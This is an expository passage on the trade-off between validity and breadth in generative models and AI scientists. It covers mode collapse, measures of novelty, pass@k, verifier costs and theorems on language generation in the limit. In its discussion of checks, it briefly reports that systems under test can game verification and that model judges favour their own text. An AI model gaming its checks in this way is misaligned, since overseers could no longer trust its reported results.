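# Breadth and validity in generative models, and what the trade-off means for AI scientists

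## What breadth and validity mean for a system that makes discoveries

A generative model is trained on examples and produces new items of the same kind, such as sentences, images, proofs or molecules. Researchers now use these models to propose scientific hypotheses and designs. A proposal is *valid* if it belongs to the target set, such as the true hypotheses, the correct proofs or the materials that a laboratory can make. A system's *breadth*, or coverage, is how much of that set it produces or can produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, named the tension between validity and breadth while studying what a generator can learn from valid examples alone.

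Breadth and validity are each trivial to achieve if the other doesn't matter. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026), a theoretical study of the same problem, gives two extreme examples, neither of which would discover anything. One generator covers all the valid strings by outputting every possible string, and the other makes no errors because it only repeats its training examples.

### Two systems compared

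Suppose a phenomenon has 1,000 possible explanations and 20 of them are correct. For example, 20 of 1,000 genes might contribute to a disease. System A makes 20 proposals, all correct, but they cover only 2 different explanations. System B makes 100 proposals, of which 12 are correct and all different from one another, and 88 are wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 20 | 100 |
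| Correct proposals | 20 | 12 |
| Valid share | 100% | 12% |
| Distinct correct explanations | 2 | 12 |
| Coverage of the 20 | 10% | 60% |

Which system is better depends on the cost of a test. Assume that a correct explanation is worth $10,000, that the laboratory spots repeated proposals and doesn't retest them, and that B's wrong proposals all differ. A needs 2 tests and B needs 100. At $10 a test, A yields a net $19,980 and B yields $119,000. At $2,000 a test, A yields $16,000 and B loses $80,000. Their net yields are equal at about $1,020 a test, roughly a tenth of what a discovery is worth.

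A's advantage also depends on the laboratory recognizing repeated proposals. If A words each proposal differently and the laboratory tests all 20, the laboratory runs ten tests per discovery, compared with about eight for B.

The same reasoning appears in general form in a mathematical model of AI-driven discovery by Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*. If the system checks every proposal and repeats within a batch are rare, the expected number of new discoveries is roughly

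budget ÷ (cost of generating + cost of checking) × chance that the check accepts a valid proposal × chance that a proposal is both valid and new.

When checking a proposal takes far more resources than generating it, making generation more efficient changes almost nothing. It helps to make the check less resource-intensive, to have it miss less, or to use a generator that more often produces something valid and new.

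### Hallucination and mode collapse

The theory counts any output outside the target set as a hallucination, which is broader than the everyday sense of a fluent falsehood from a chatbot. It includes a reasonable hypothesis that turns out to be false. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's account, a generator errs early on because it produces strings that belong to a candidate language consistent with the examples so far, but not to the true language. The scientific counterpart is a hypothesis that fits all the existing data but fails the next experiment.

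Mode collapse is the opposite failure, in which a generator's outputs narrow to a small part of the valid set. The term comes from image generation with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network turns random numbers into images while a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. A "mode" is a peak in the distribution of real data, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the name to generators that reproduce only a few of the peaks.

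Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes how mode collapse happens in a GAN. The generator can come to map every random input to the one output that the discriminator currently rates as most realistic. In a toy test with several clusters of points, a GAN produced one cluster at a time and moved on whenever the discriminator learned to reject it. In practice, complete collapse was rare but partial collapse was common, such as a batch of pictures showing the same dog from different angles. Each picture may be good, so the fault is visible only across the batch. Developers do not ordinarily train language models against a discriminator of this kind, so for those models "mode collapse" means a loss of variety from any cause.

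### Three senses of "new"

A discovery also has to be new relative to some reference point. Three such points are in use, and a proposal can be new relative to one but not another.

**New to the training data.** Kleinberg and Mullainathan require the generator to output valid strings that are absent from the examples it has seen. Checking whether a real model's output is new means searching the model's training data, which outsiders can do only if the developer has disclosed it. Even then, a search for matching text will miss paraphrases.

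A literature search can test whether an idea is **new to the published record**. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) surveys automated versions of this test. One converts texts into numerical vectors that place similar meanings close together, then averages an idea's distance to the five most similar earlier abstracts. By this measure, an idea in a crowded field looks less novel than one in a sparse field, whatever its merits. Another method breaks findings into statements of the form "subject, relation, object" and looks for statements missing from a database of earlier ones, so its accuracy depends on how complete the database is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that only 38% reported any method of checking novelty.

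*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) adds the condition that an output must be new relative to the system's own earlier ones, so that a generator cannot satisfy the definition by repeating itself. One way to compare outputs with each other is the Vendi score, which Shahhosseini and colleagues describe. It estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set, so three near-identical ideas score about 1 and three unrelated ones score 3. System A's 20 proposals, split evenly between two unrelated explanations, would score 2. System B's would score close to 100 if they were all unrelated, even though 88 are wrong, because the score does not measure validity.

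A result published after a model's training ended is new to the training data but not to the record. An idea from an obscure web forum may be in the training data but new to the record. A model that produces the same unpublished hypothesis fifty times has produced only one new thing by the third standard.

### How developers build and sample a language model

Most of the systems at issue contain a language model. A *base model* is such a model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant or a reasoner. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the usual stages:

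- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues next-token training on pairs of prompts and good responses.
- **Preference optimisation** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation trains on the pairs themselves, without first fitting a separate model of what people like.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model make attempts and raises the probability of those that earn a reward. In the version with *verifiable rewards*, a fixed rule supplies the reward, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right.

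According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), developers pretrained the 7-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3, an open model family, on 6 trillion tokens. To make the reasoning version, they fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, then trained it on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then used reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two different recipes: Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, and a variant of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. "Post-training" therefore covers a range of procedures, and a result about one may not hold for another.

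*Sampling temperature* affects breadth when a model generates text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token and draws one at random, and temperature sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 keeps the odds at 4 to 1, 0.5 raises them to 16 to 1, and 2 lowers them to 2 to 1. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied, but the variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas, and unlikely tokens include mistakes as well as good ideas.

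Since sampling is random, evaluators often allow several attempts. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If attempts at a single problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k (*Pass@K Policy Optimization*, 2025). In practice, evaluators draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits this estimator to the paper on the code-writing model Codex.

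Pass@k rewards a system for finding one correct answer. As *LUMOS* (2026) points out, it doesn't measure how diverse the correct answers are. With p = 0.12, system B's pass@10 is about 72%. System A scores 100% at every k, though it can produce only 2 of the 20 explanations and B can produce 12. Pass@k is a reasonable measure when one proof is enough, but a poor measure of how much of the valid set a system can reach.

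### The loop, and what checks cost

An *AI scientist* is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, designs or research plans, and carries out or directs some of the checking. Avestimehr and colleagues describe its work as a cycle. The system generates candidates, a *verifier* accepts or rejects each one, the system adds the accepted candidates to its stock, and developers retrain the generator on that stock. Many systems skip the retraining and keep accepted results in a file that the model consults.

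A verifier can be anything from a proof checker to a laboratory experiment, and it can make two kinds of error. It can reject a valid proposal (a *false negative*) or accept an invalid one (a *false positive*). Avestimehr and colleagues stress that false negatives slow discovery down, whereas false positives corrupt the stock of knowledge. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of valid proposals and 5% of invalid ones. Of system B's 100 proposals, it will accept on average 10.8 valid ones and 4.4 invalid ones. About 29% of the accepted proposals are therefore invalid, even though the verifier rejects 95% of invalid proposals. This share depends on how many invalid proposals the generator produces as well as on the verifier's error rates.

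The table orders the common checks roughly by cost. The costs are typical, and individual cases vary a great deal.

| Check | Typical cost | What a pass establishes | How a wrong proposal can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Seconds of computing | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement does not express the intended claim |
| Unit test | Seconds to minutes | The program behaves correctly on the tested inputs | The fault lies in an untested case |
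| Simulation | Minutes to weeks of computing | The design works in the simulated model | The model omits or misstates something that matters |
| Expert opinion | Hours of a specialist's time | An informed reader finds the idea plausible | The writing persuades, or the whole field shares a mistake |
| Laboratory experiment | Days to years, plus materials | The predicted effect appeared under test conditions | Noise, a misread measurement, or a different cause |

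A more expensive check isn't always more reliable. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how strongly a pass implies that a claim is true and how hard the check is for the system under test to game. Formal proof is at the top, followed by executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators. Expert judgment is sixth, even though an expert's afternoon can cost more than a simulation. A language model's own opinion, which costs almost nothing, is last. Ding and colleagues cite studies in which a strong model judge agreed with human preferences about 80% of the time, but also studies in which such judges favoured their own text.

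The loop behaves very differently at the two ends of the range. Avestimehr and colleagues set the false-positive rate at zero for formal proofs and assume that the checker accepts every correct proof. A hypothesis that needs new instruments or years of observation has close to zero chance of being accepted soon enough to be useful, however good it is.

Running a cheap check before an expensive one can reverse the earlier comparison. Suppose a simulation that costs almost nothing removes 80 of system B's 88 wrong proposals and one of its 12 correct ones. The laboratory then runs 19 tests instead of 100. At 2,000 dollars per test, B now nets 72,000 dollars, compared with A's 16,000. A broad, error-prone generator is therefore much more useful in a field that has a cheap and fairly accurate way to filter proposals.

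### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem applies to every system that meets its assumptions. Kleinberg and Wei place no limit on computation, so their impossibility results apply to any architecture, while their positive results show only what is possible in principle. But an AI scientist may not meet a theorem's assumptions. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, the generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs are right, whereas an AI scientist with a working verifier does, though verification takes resources.

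Controlled experiments can identify causes. The 13 Olmo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* include one base model and models trained from it, so the differences between them come from later training. But the training stages differ in both data and method, which makes it hard to tell which is responsible, and the models are small, at 7 billion parameters.

A benchmark with a list of correct answers can measure valid share and coverage together, as in the example of systems A and B. But the list contains only answers people already knew, which may have been in the model's training data, and a correct new idea counts as an error.

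Surveys of scientists record which proposals specialists find original, plausible or worth pursuing. Shahhosseini and colleagues call expert review the gold standard for judging ideas, but note that it is slow, costly and subjective. Even a high rating is a prediction made before anyone has run the experiment.

Field records, meaning accounts of what deployed systems have found, involve unknown answers and real costs. They tend to leave out how many attempts failed, and without that count nobody can compute the share of results that were valid. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 systems they studied had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. They warn that a reported result may have been selected afterwards from many attempts. Coverage is even harder to measure, because at the edge of a science nobody has a complete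 list of the valid answers.

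## What can be generated from valid examples alone

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that valid examples alone are enough for validity, even without prior odds on which candidates are plausible. Later papers proved that valid examples are usually not enough for breadth, and worked out which extra information would be sufficient.

### The game

An adversary and a generator are given the same list of candidate sets. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each candidate has infinitely many members, so that the generator can't run out of new items to output. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target and reveals its members one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but every member must eventually appear. After each reveal, the generator outputs one item and gets no feedback on whether it was valid.

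The generator succeeds if, from some step onward, every output is an item in the target that has not yet been revealed. That step can come arbitrarily late, and nothing indicates when it has been reached. In the papers, the items are strings and the candidates are languages, but the proofs also apply to whole numbers, and to molecules or hypotheses written as text.

As a running example, let the items be the positive integers. The target is either the full set or, for some number j, the thin set T(j), which contains the numbers from 1 to j and all the powers of 10. For instance, T(7) is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The list starts with the full set, followed by T(1), T(2), T(3) and the rest.

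### Generating is easier than identifying

In 1967, Mark Gold studied an older version of the game in which the player has to name the target. After each reveal, the player guesses a candidate, and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some step onward. According to *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026), Gold was motivated by a claim from psycholinguistics that infants learn grammar from valid sentences alone. Researchers now dispute that claim, partly because parents may signal which sentences are wrong.

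In the running example, no learner can succeed at Gold's task for every candidate. The adversary first reveals members of T(1), the powers of 10, until the learner guesses T(1). It then reveals 2 and more powers of 10 until the learner guesses T(2), then reveals 3, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, the adversary keeps revealing members of that thin set forever, and the learner fails on it. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the adversary eventually reveals every positive integer, so the target is the full set, and the learner fails because it guesses a thin set infinitely many times.

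Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an argument of this kind for arithmetic progressions. Gold had shown that identification is impossible even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages allow identification, and few interesting infinite lists do.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for *every* countable list. The adversary is as powerful as Gold's, and the generator gets as little feedback as Gold's learner. But the generator doesn't have to identify the target, only to find new elements of it.

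The theorem covers even lists whose candidates have nothing in common. The running example is a simpler case because powers of 10 belong to every candidate. A generator could output them without using the data and be valid from the start, provided it skipped those already revealed.

### The algorithm, step by step

Two simpler methods fail, and their failures explain the design. One generates from the first candidate on the list that fits the data. In the running example, the full set comes first and fits any data. If the target is T(7), this generator stays with the full set forever and keeps outputting numbers such as 8, because valid examples alone cannot rule out a candidate that is too large.

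The other simple method is to output only items that belong to every candidate that fits the data. Such outputs are always valid, but there may not be any. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a list of candidates, each an arithmetic progression plus an arbitrary finite set of extra integers. Any finite sample might consist entirely of extras, so no unseen number is certain to be valid. Generation is still possible if the generator takes the two largest numbers revealed so far and outputs the number the same distance beyond the larger one. Once the adversary has revealed two numbers larger than every extra, the two largest both come from the progression, and so does the output.

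The general algorithm does the following at step t:

1. It takes the first t candidates on the list.
2. It discards any that lack a revealed item. The remaining candidates are *consistent*.
3. Among these, it keeps each one that is a subset of every consistent candidate before it on the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call these candidates *critical*.
4. It outputs the lowest-numbered unrevealed item from the last critical candidate.

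Each critical candidate is contained in the ones before it, so the last is the narrowest. The table shows the algorithm's steps when the target is T(7) and the adversary reveals the members of T(7) in increasing order.

| Step | Revealed | Candidates in scope | Critical chain | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Full set | Full set | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Full set, T(1) | Full set | 3 | Yes |
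| 6 | 6 | Full set, T(1) to T(5) | Full set | 7 | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | Full set, T(1) to T(6) | Full set | 8 | No |
| 8 | 10 | Full set, T(1) to T(7) | Full set, T(7) | 100 | Yes |
| 9 | 100 | Full set, T(1) to T(8) | Full set, T(7) | 1,000 | Yes |

The error at step 7 happens because T(7) is eighth on the list and has not yet come into scope. T(8) comes into scope at step 9 and fits the data, but it never becomes critical because it contains 8 and so is not a subset of T(7). Every output from step 8 onward is valid.

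The proof for an arbitrary list follows the same pattern. Only finitely many candidates come before the target. If one of them lacks some member of the target, the adversary must eventually reveal that member, and the candidate is inconsistent from then on. After finitely many steps, every surviving earlier candidate contains the target, so the target is critical and stays critical. Once the target is also in scope, the algorithm chooses either the target or a candidate further down the chain, which lies inside the target. The algorithm never identifies which candidate in the chain is the target, and by Gold's result it could not do so in general.

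Step 3 requires checking whether one infinite set lies inside another, which may be impossible for any computer program. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore give a second version that only tests whether a given item belongs to a given candidate. It compares longer and longer finite portions of the candidates instead of the whole sets.

How narrow the outputs become depends on the order of the list and on the adversary's pace. Suppose the target is the full set. If the adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on, the thin set that fits the data usually comes into scope one step too late, and the algorithm outputs the next integer. The exceptions are steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. At step 10, for instance, T(9) is already in scope and fits the data, so the output is 100. But if the adversary reveals each number twice, the thin set comes into scope in time. The algorithm then outputs 2 at the first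 step and only powers of 10 after that, so it produces just seven of the first million integers. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the algorithm chooses thinner and thinner candidates on some lists, and their share of the target falls towards zero.

### Why a valid generator cannot be exhaustive

A better algorithm would not remove this problem. For any finite sample from the full set, let m be the largest number in it that is not a power of 10. T(m) contains the whole sample, so no finite sample rules out every thin candidate. Above m, only the powers of 10 are valid under every remaining candidate. After seeing 1 to 500, a generator that outputs 734 is right if the target is the full set and wrong if it is T(500). It can avoid that risk only by falling back on powers of 10.

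*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) proves a formal version of this dilemma. It defines breadth by what a generator would produce if the examples stopped at some step and the generator kept going. A generator is *exhaustive* if two conditions hold at every step from some point onward. Its continued output would contain at most finitely many invalid items, and that output, together with all earlier examples and outputs, would include the whole target.

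Suppose a generator were exhaustive for every candidate in the running example. The adversary could defeat it with a version of the strategy used against Gold's learner:

1. Reveal the members of T(1) in order. Wait until the generator's continued output would contain only finitely many numbers outside T(1).
2. Reveal 2, then continue with further powers of 10, as if the target were T(2). Wait until the continued output would contain only finitely many numbers outside T(2).
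3. Reveal 3 and do the same for T(3), then 4 for T(4), and so on without end.

Every wait ends, because otherwise the adversary would go on to reveal that entire thin set, and the generator would have failed on it. The adversary therefore eventually reveals every positive integer, so the target is the full set. But at the end of each wait, the continued output contains only finitely many numbers that are not powers of 10, and only finitely many items have already been revealed or generated. The full set contains infinitely many numbers that are not powers of 10, so the generator would miss infinitely many valid items if the examples stopped there. There is always another wait, so the generator never becomes exhaustive for the full set.

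The argument holds even if the generator has unlimited memory and computing power. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove the theorem for a similar list, which contains the set of all integers and, for each i, the set of integers from −i upward. They extend it to randomised generators that only have to meet each of the two requirements with probability above one half.

The theorem concerns what a generator could produce if the examples stopped. While examples keep arriving, a generator can produce a much denser set than the powers of 10. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) states that a generator can guarantee a lower density of one half for every countable list.

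### Exactly when breadth is possible

Some lists do allow full breadth, and Angluin's work on identification supplies the test. A list satisfies *Angluin's condition* if every candidate L has a finite "tell-tale", a set of members of L such that no other candidate containing them is a proper subset of L. Once the adversary has revealed the tell-tale, a learner can name L without the danger that the real target is something smaller inside it. (For a computer to carry out the identification, some program must also be able to list the tell-tales.)

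The running example fails the test because, for any finite set of positive integers, some thin set contains it, so the full set has no tell-tale. But if the list stops at T(100), the number 101 is a tell-tale for the full set, because the full set is the only candidate that contains it.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that a generator cannot achieve full breadth without errors on any list for which identification is impossible. Their proof covers generators for which a program can determine whether any given item is a possible output. These include every model that writes one token at a time, even one that calls other software such as a code interpreter. If such a generator were both valid and broad, a learner could identify the target by comparing the generator's possible outputs with the candidates, which would contradict the results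 of Gold and Angluin.

Drawing the examples independently at random from the target, instead of letting an adversary choose them, does not remove the trade-off between validity and breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, with random draws, the probability of failing at validity alone can shrink exponentially with the number of examples. But on lists that do not allow identification, the probability of failing to achieve both validity and breadth does not tend to zero for at least one combination of target and source of examples.

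Charikar and Pabbaraju's theorem covered every generator, but only for particular lists. Kalavasis and colleagues proved theirs for every non-identifiable list, with restrictions on the generator. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) removed both limits with results for all generators and all countable lists, and the answer depends on how breadth is defined. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently obtained the matching result for exhaustive generation.

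| Definition of breadth | Invalid outputs allowed | Valid items it may miss | Possible exactly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | None | Angluin's condition holds |
| Unambiguous | Some, if the output set is closer to the target than to any other candidate | Some, on the same terms | Angluin's condition holds |
| Approximate | None | Finitely many | The weak condition holds |
| Exhaustive | Finitely many | None, counting items already revealed or generated | The weak condition holds |

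The weak condition relaxes Angluin's by allowing another candidate to contain the tell-tale and be a proper subset of L, as long as it lacks only finitely many members of L. Consider a list containing the set of all positive integers and, for each i, the set of all positive integers except i. This list fails Angluin's condition but passes the weak one. A generator that outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, regardless of the data, makes at most one mistake and misses nothing, so it is exhaustive. The regular languages fail even the weak condition, as does the running example, where every thin set lacks infinitely many members of the full set.

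Angluin's condition matters for more than breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that it is necessary for any property that a generator can have for only one candidate at a time. Without it, no method can even guarantee that a generator will eventually hallucinate at a strictly lower rate for the target than for every other candidate. They also show that all four definitions in the table require the full condition if the generator's set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. A model that is trained once and then frozen resembles that case.

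A real system can only consider finitely many hypotheses, and every finite list satisfies Angluin's condition, but the practical difficulty remains. If the list is cut off at T(100), the adversary can still withhold every number that would distinguish the full set for as long as it likes, and until one appears the generator is in the same position as before. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a list of two candidates, all strings and the strings of even length. No fixed number of examples is enough to identify the target, because the adversary can open with that many even-length strings whichever candidate is the target. For valid generation, however, every finite list has a fixed number of examples that is always enough.

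A stronger reservation is that the definitions depend only on whether an output has any chance of appearing. An ordinary language model sampled at a temperature of 1 gives almost every string some tiny probability, so by these definitions it is broad and invalid, even if only one in a billion of its outputs is an error. The theorems rule out combining perfect breadth with perfect validity, but they do not determine how many errors a system must make to reach a given breadth.

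### What invalid examples change

Gold proved that identification is possible for every countable list if the adversary reveals every item in the universe, valid or not, and labels each one correctly. In their paper on limits, Kalavasis and colleagues use this result to show that valid generation with full breadth is possible for every countable list. The probability of failure falls exponentially as the number of random labelled examples grows.

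The learner uses the same method that failed earlier, going down the list and adopting the first candidate that agrees with the data. It works now because, if a candidate is too large, the data eventually include an invalid item that the candidate contains. In the running example, if the target is T(7), two labels are enough to identify it. "7 is valid" eliminates T(1) to T(6), and "8 is invalid" eliminates the full set and every thin set from T(8) upward. If the target is the full set, no finite number of labels proves it, but the learner names it from the start and is never wrong, because the full set is first on the list and no label contradicts it.

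A generator needs invalid examples to eliminate candidates that are too large, because valid examples eliminate only those that are too small. Without invalid examples, it can guard against a candidate that is too large only by moving to a smaller one, and so it loses breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, because people's rejections of a model's outputs act as negative examples. But the theorem requires much more than post-training provides. It assumes that the labels are always correct and that every invalid item is eventually labeled.

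### Asking questions instead of waiting for labels

A generator might also choose which items to ask about. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already asks whether an item belongs to a given *candidate*, but this only explores the list of candidates. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), which tabulates this literature by type of feedback, notes that such questions are not enough for breadth. Asking whether an item belongs to the *target* provides new information, as an experiment does. Charikar and Pabbaraju introduced a version of the game in which the generator may ask one such question at each step.

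Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, found that asking questions can let generators succeed on more collections, but only if the number of questions is unlimited. If a generator can succeed on a collection with at most i questions, for any fixed i, another generator can succeed on it with none.

Their proof replaces the oracle, the source of true answers, with the data. At each step the new generator reruns the old one from the beginning. When the old generator queries an item, the new one returns "yes" if the adversary has already revealed that item and "no" otherwise. A "yes" is always correct, and a wrong "no" becomes "yes" once the adversary reveals the item, which it eventually must. Correcting an answer can change later queries, but each run makes at most i queries, so only finitely many sequences of answers are possible.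 The first answer that differs from the previous run always changes from "no" to "yes", so a sequence never returns once it has been replaced. The answers therefore eventually stop changing, and by then all of them are correct.

Generation from a countable list is already possible without questions, so for validity this theorem adds something only for uncountable collections. In the running example, a fixed budget of questions still does not make exhaustive generation possible. The adversary answers "yes" to every question and moves on to a thin set that includes all the numbers the generator has asked about. When the budget runs out, the adversary continues with the staged strategy described above. The final target is the full set, which is consistent with every answer the adversary gave.

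Bai and colleagues show that a learner that can ask unlimited questions can identify the target in any countable list of candidates, and so generate from all of the target. The learner asks about every item in turn and adopts the first candidate that agrees with the answers and the revealed examples. If the target is T(7), the answers about 7 and 8 are enough to identify it.

### How many examples a generator needs

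All these results concern what happens eventually. For a finite list of candidates, there is also a fixed number of examples after which a generator can stay valid permanently, whichever candidate is the target and whatever order the examples arrive in. This number depends on the largest finite overlap among any group of candidates. Suppose some group has exactly 1,000 items in common. An adversary can reveal all 1,000, and the generator then has no new item that is valid for the whole group. Once the sample is larger than every such finite overlap, the candidates that still fit have infinitely many items in common, and the generator can safely output any of these it has not yet seen.

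*Language Generation* (2025) calculated how large this number can be for several families of languages. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) extended the analysis to false examples, prompts and a limited number of questions. They also added partially ordered languages, whose recognising machines can never return to a state after leaving it. Their upper bounds give the following numbers for three candidates over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a five-state machine.

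| | Regular languages | Partially ordered languages |
|---|---|---|
| Valid examples only | 2^125, about 4 × 10^37 | 2^13 = 8,192 |
| With one question about the target | 2^25, about 34 million | 2^9 = 512 |
| With up to ten false examples among the data | 30 more than with valid examples only | 8,222 |

To get the saving from one question, the generator picks two candidates that are still possible and asks about an item that belongs to only one of them. Either answer eliminates at least one candidate. A question that halved the list would eliminate more, but such questions do not always exist. Butoi and Cotterell construct lists of n candidates on which every answer either eliminates at most one candidate or leaves only one. With ten candidates, the generator still needs more than 1,024 examples after eight questions.

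Context-free languages can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. For any finite list of candidate context-free languages, a finite number of examples is enough, but no algorithm can compute that number in advance from the candidates' descriptions.

These are worst-case figures for when a generator stops making mistakes, and it may make only a few before then. Butoi and Cotterell cite a result that, for any finite list of n candidates, some learner makes at most log₂ n mistakes, rounded down, which is nine for 1,000 candidates. A user may therefore see a long run of valid outputs while the data still allow another mistake.

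Bai and colleagues proved that asking a few questions does not change what is possible in the limit, but it can sometimes cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 10^30, as with the regular languages in the table.

### A reading for science

None of these papers is about scientific publishing, so what follows is an interpretation. A scientific literature resembles the adversary's stream of valid examples to the extent that it includes successes and leaves out failures. Suppose a chemistry database lists only compounds that someone has made. It may fit both the hypothesis that every compound in a family is stable and the hypothesis that only the small ones and one special series are. Adding more small compounds will never show which hypothesis is right. A model trained on this database can propose new members of the special series, which is safe but narrow, or large compounds from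 the whole family, which is broader but may be wrong. A single recorded failure with a large compound outside the special series would count against the broader hypothesis, just as "8 is invalid" counts against the full set.

On this reading, notebooks of failed syntheses and reports of null results are useful to a generator out of proportion to their number. These negative examples let it be both broad and valid, which more successes may never do.

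The comparison is inexact in several ways. A real literature contains false positives. Bai and colleagues construct collections on which a single false example makes generation impossible, though for the finite lists of Butoi and Cotterell, a known maximum number of errors only modestly increases the data required. A failed experiment is also a less reliable label than the theory assumes, since the cause may be an impure reagent rather than a wrong hypothesis. Scientists also do not treat every candidate that fits the data as equally credible. If background theory makes the special series look contrived, a broad proposal is a reasonable bet even though no theorem guarantees it.

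An AI scientist that can run its own experiments is closer to the game with questions. A single round of testing before the laboratory closes corresponds to a fixed number of questions, which can eliminate particular errors but does not change the long-run limits. Continued testing corresponds to an unlimited number of questions, with which full breadth is possible. Unlike experiments, however, questions in the game take no time or money to answer, and the answers are always right.

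## How much breadth a valid generator can guarantee

On many lists of candidates, no generator can learn to produce the whole target from valid examples alone. Recent theorems establish how large a part it can guarantee. For every countable list, that part is half, measured as an average over the whole target. The guarantee can fall to zero if the generator must cover every region of the target or produce the important items by a deadline.

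### Density along a ranking

Suppose someone has ranked all the items by importance. Let K[n] be the n highest-ranked members of the target, and let D be the set of valid items that the generator outputs before the adversary reveals them. The *lower density* of the generator's output is

lim inf (n → ∞) |D ∩ K[n]| ÷ n,

which is the lowest level to which the covered share keeps returning as n grows. If the target is the positive integers, a generator that outputs every second integer has a lower density of one half, and one that outputs only powers of 10 has a lower density of zero.

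With one output per example, no generator can guarantee more than half of the target, even if it knows what the target is. Suppose the adversary always reveals the smallest number that neither player has named. It reveals 1, the generator outputs 2, the adversary reveals 3, and so on. The adversary must eventually reveal the generator's numbers too, but it can do so rarely enough that the generator's share hardly changes.

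Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm has a lower density of zero on some lists. *Density Measures for Language Generation* gave the first algorithm with a positive guarantee, 1/8, for every countable list. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) then raised the guarantee to the maximum of 1/2. A generator that learns only from valid examples can therefore guarantee as large a share as one that knows the target from the start.

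This is compatible with the impossibility of exhaustive generation, because density counts everything the generator produces over the whole run, not just what it would produce if the examples stopped.

The running example has the full set and the thin sets T(j), each made up of the numbers 1 to j and the powers of 10. If the target is the full set but the adversary has so far revealed only 1 to 7 and some powers of 10, a cautious generator may be working from T(7). If the examples stopped there, it would output powers of 10 forever. But the adversary must eventually reveal every member of the target. Once it reveals a number outside T(7), the generator can return to the full set and output the small numbers it had skipped.

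Some generators name a candidate at each step and eventually name only subsets of the target. *Density Measures for Language Generation* shows that some lists make these swings unavoidable for such generators, which must keep returning to candidates that make up a smaller and smaller share of the target. The paper also gives an algorithm that names the target itself infinitely often.

The guarantee shrinks in proportion if the adversary never reveals part of the target. Kleinberg and Wei show that if the revealed part has lower density α, the best possible guarantee is α/2. For example, a stream that covers 20% of the target supports a guarantee of 10%. With part of the target hidden, the generator may be unable to identify any candidate that lies inside the target. Suppose each candidate contains every positive integer except one, the target lacks some odd number, and the adversary reveals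 only even numbers. The examples then never show which odd number is missing. The generator can still succeed by outputting numbers that belong to all of the first k candidates that fit the data, with k slowly increasing. Every output is valid once these candidates include the target.

### Why enlarging the scope slowly prevents collapse

The original algorithm considers one more candidate at every step. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes the algorithm miss almost all of the target. Candidate i contains the numbers 1 to i and every number from 2^i upward. The target is candidate 1, which contains every positive integer, and the adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t, the algorithm considers candidate t for the first time. Of those considered so far, it is the narrowest that fits the data, so the algorithm outputs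 2^t. From the third step on, each new example rules out the candidate in use, and the algorithm moves to the next one. It therefore outputs only powers of 2, which make up 19 of the first million integers.

Cai and colleagues use the term *switch loss* for an example that lies outside the candidate in use. Switch losses reduce density because the adversary gains a number that the generator was avoiding. Their *patient-scope* algorithm makes them rare:

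1. It uses the last critical candidate in scope, as the original algorithm does, and outputs the smallest number there that neither player has named.
2. It brings further candidates into scope only after using the same candidate for 2^τ steps. The counter τ starts at 1 and rises by one whenever the candidate in use changes.
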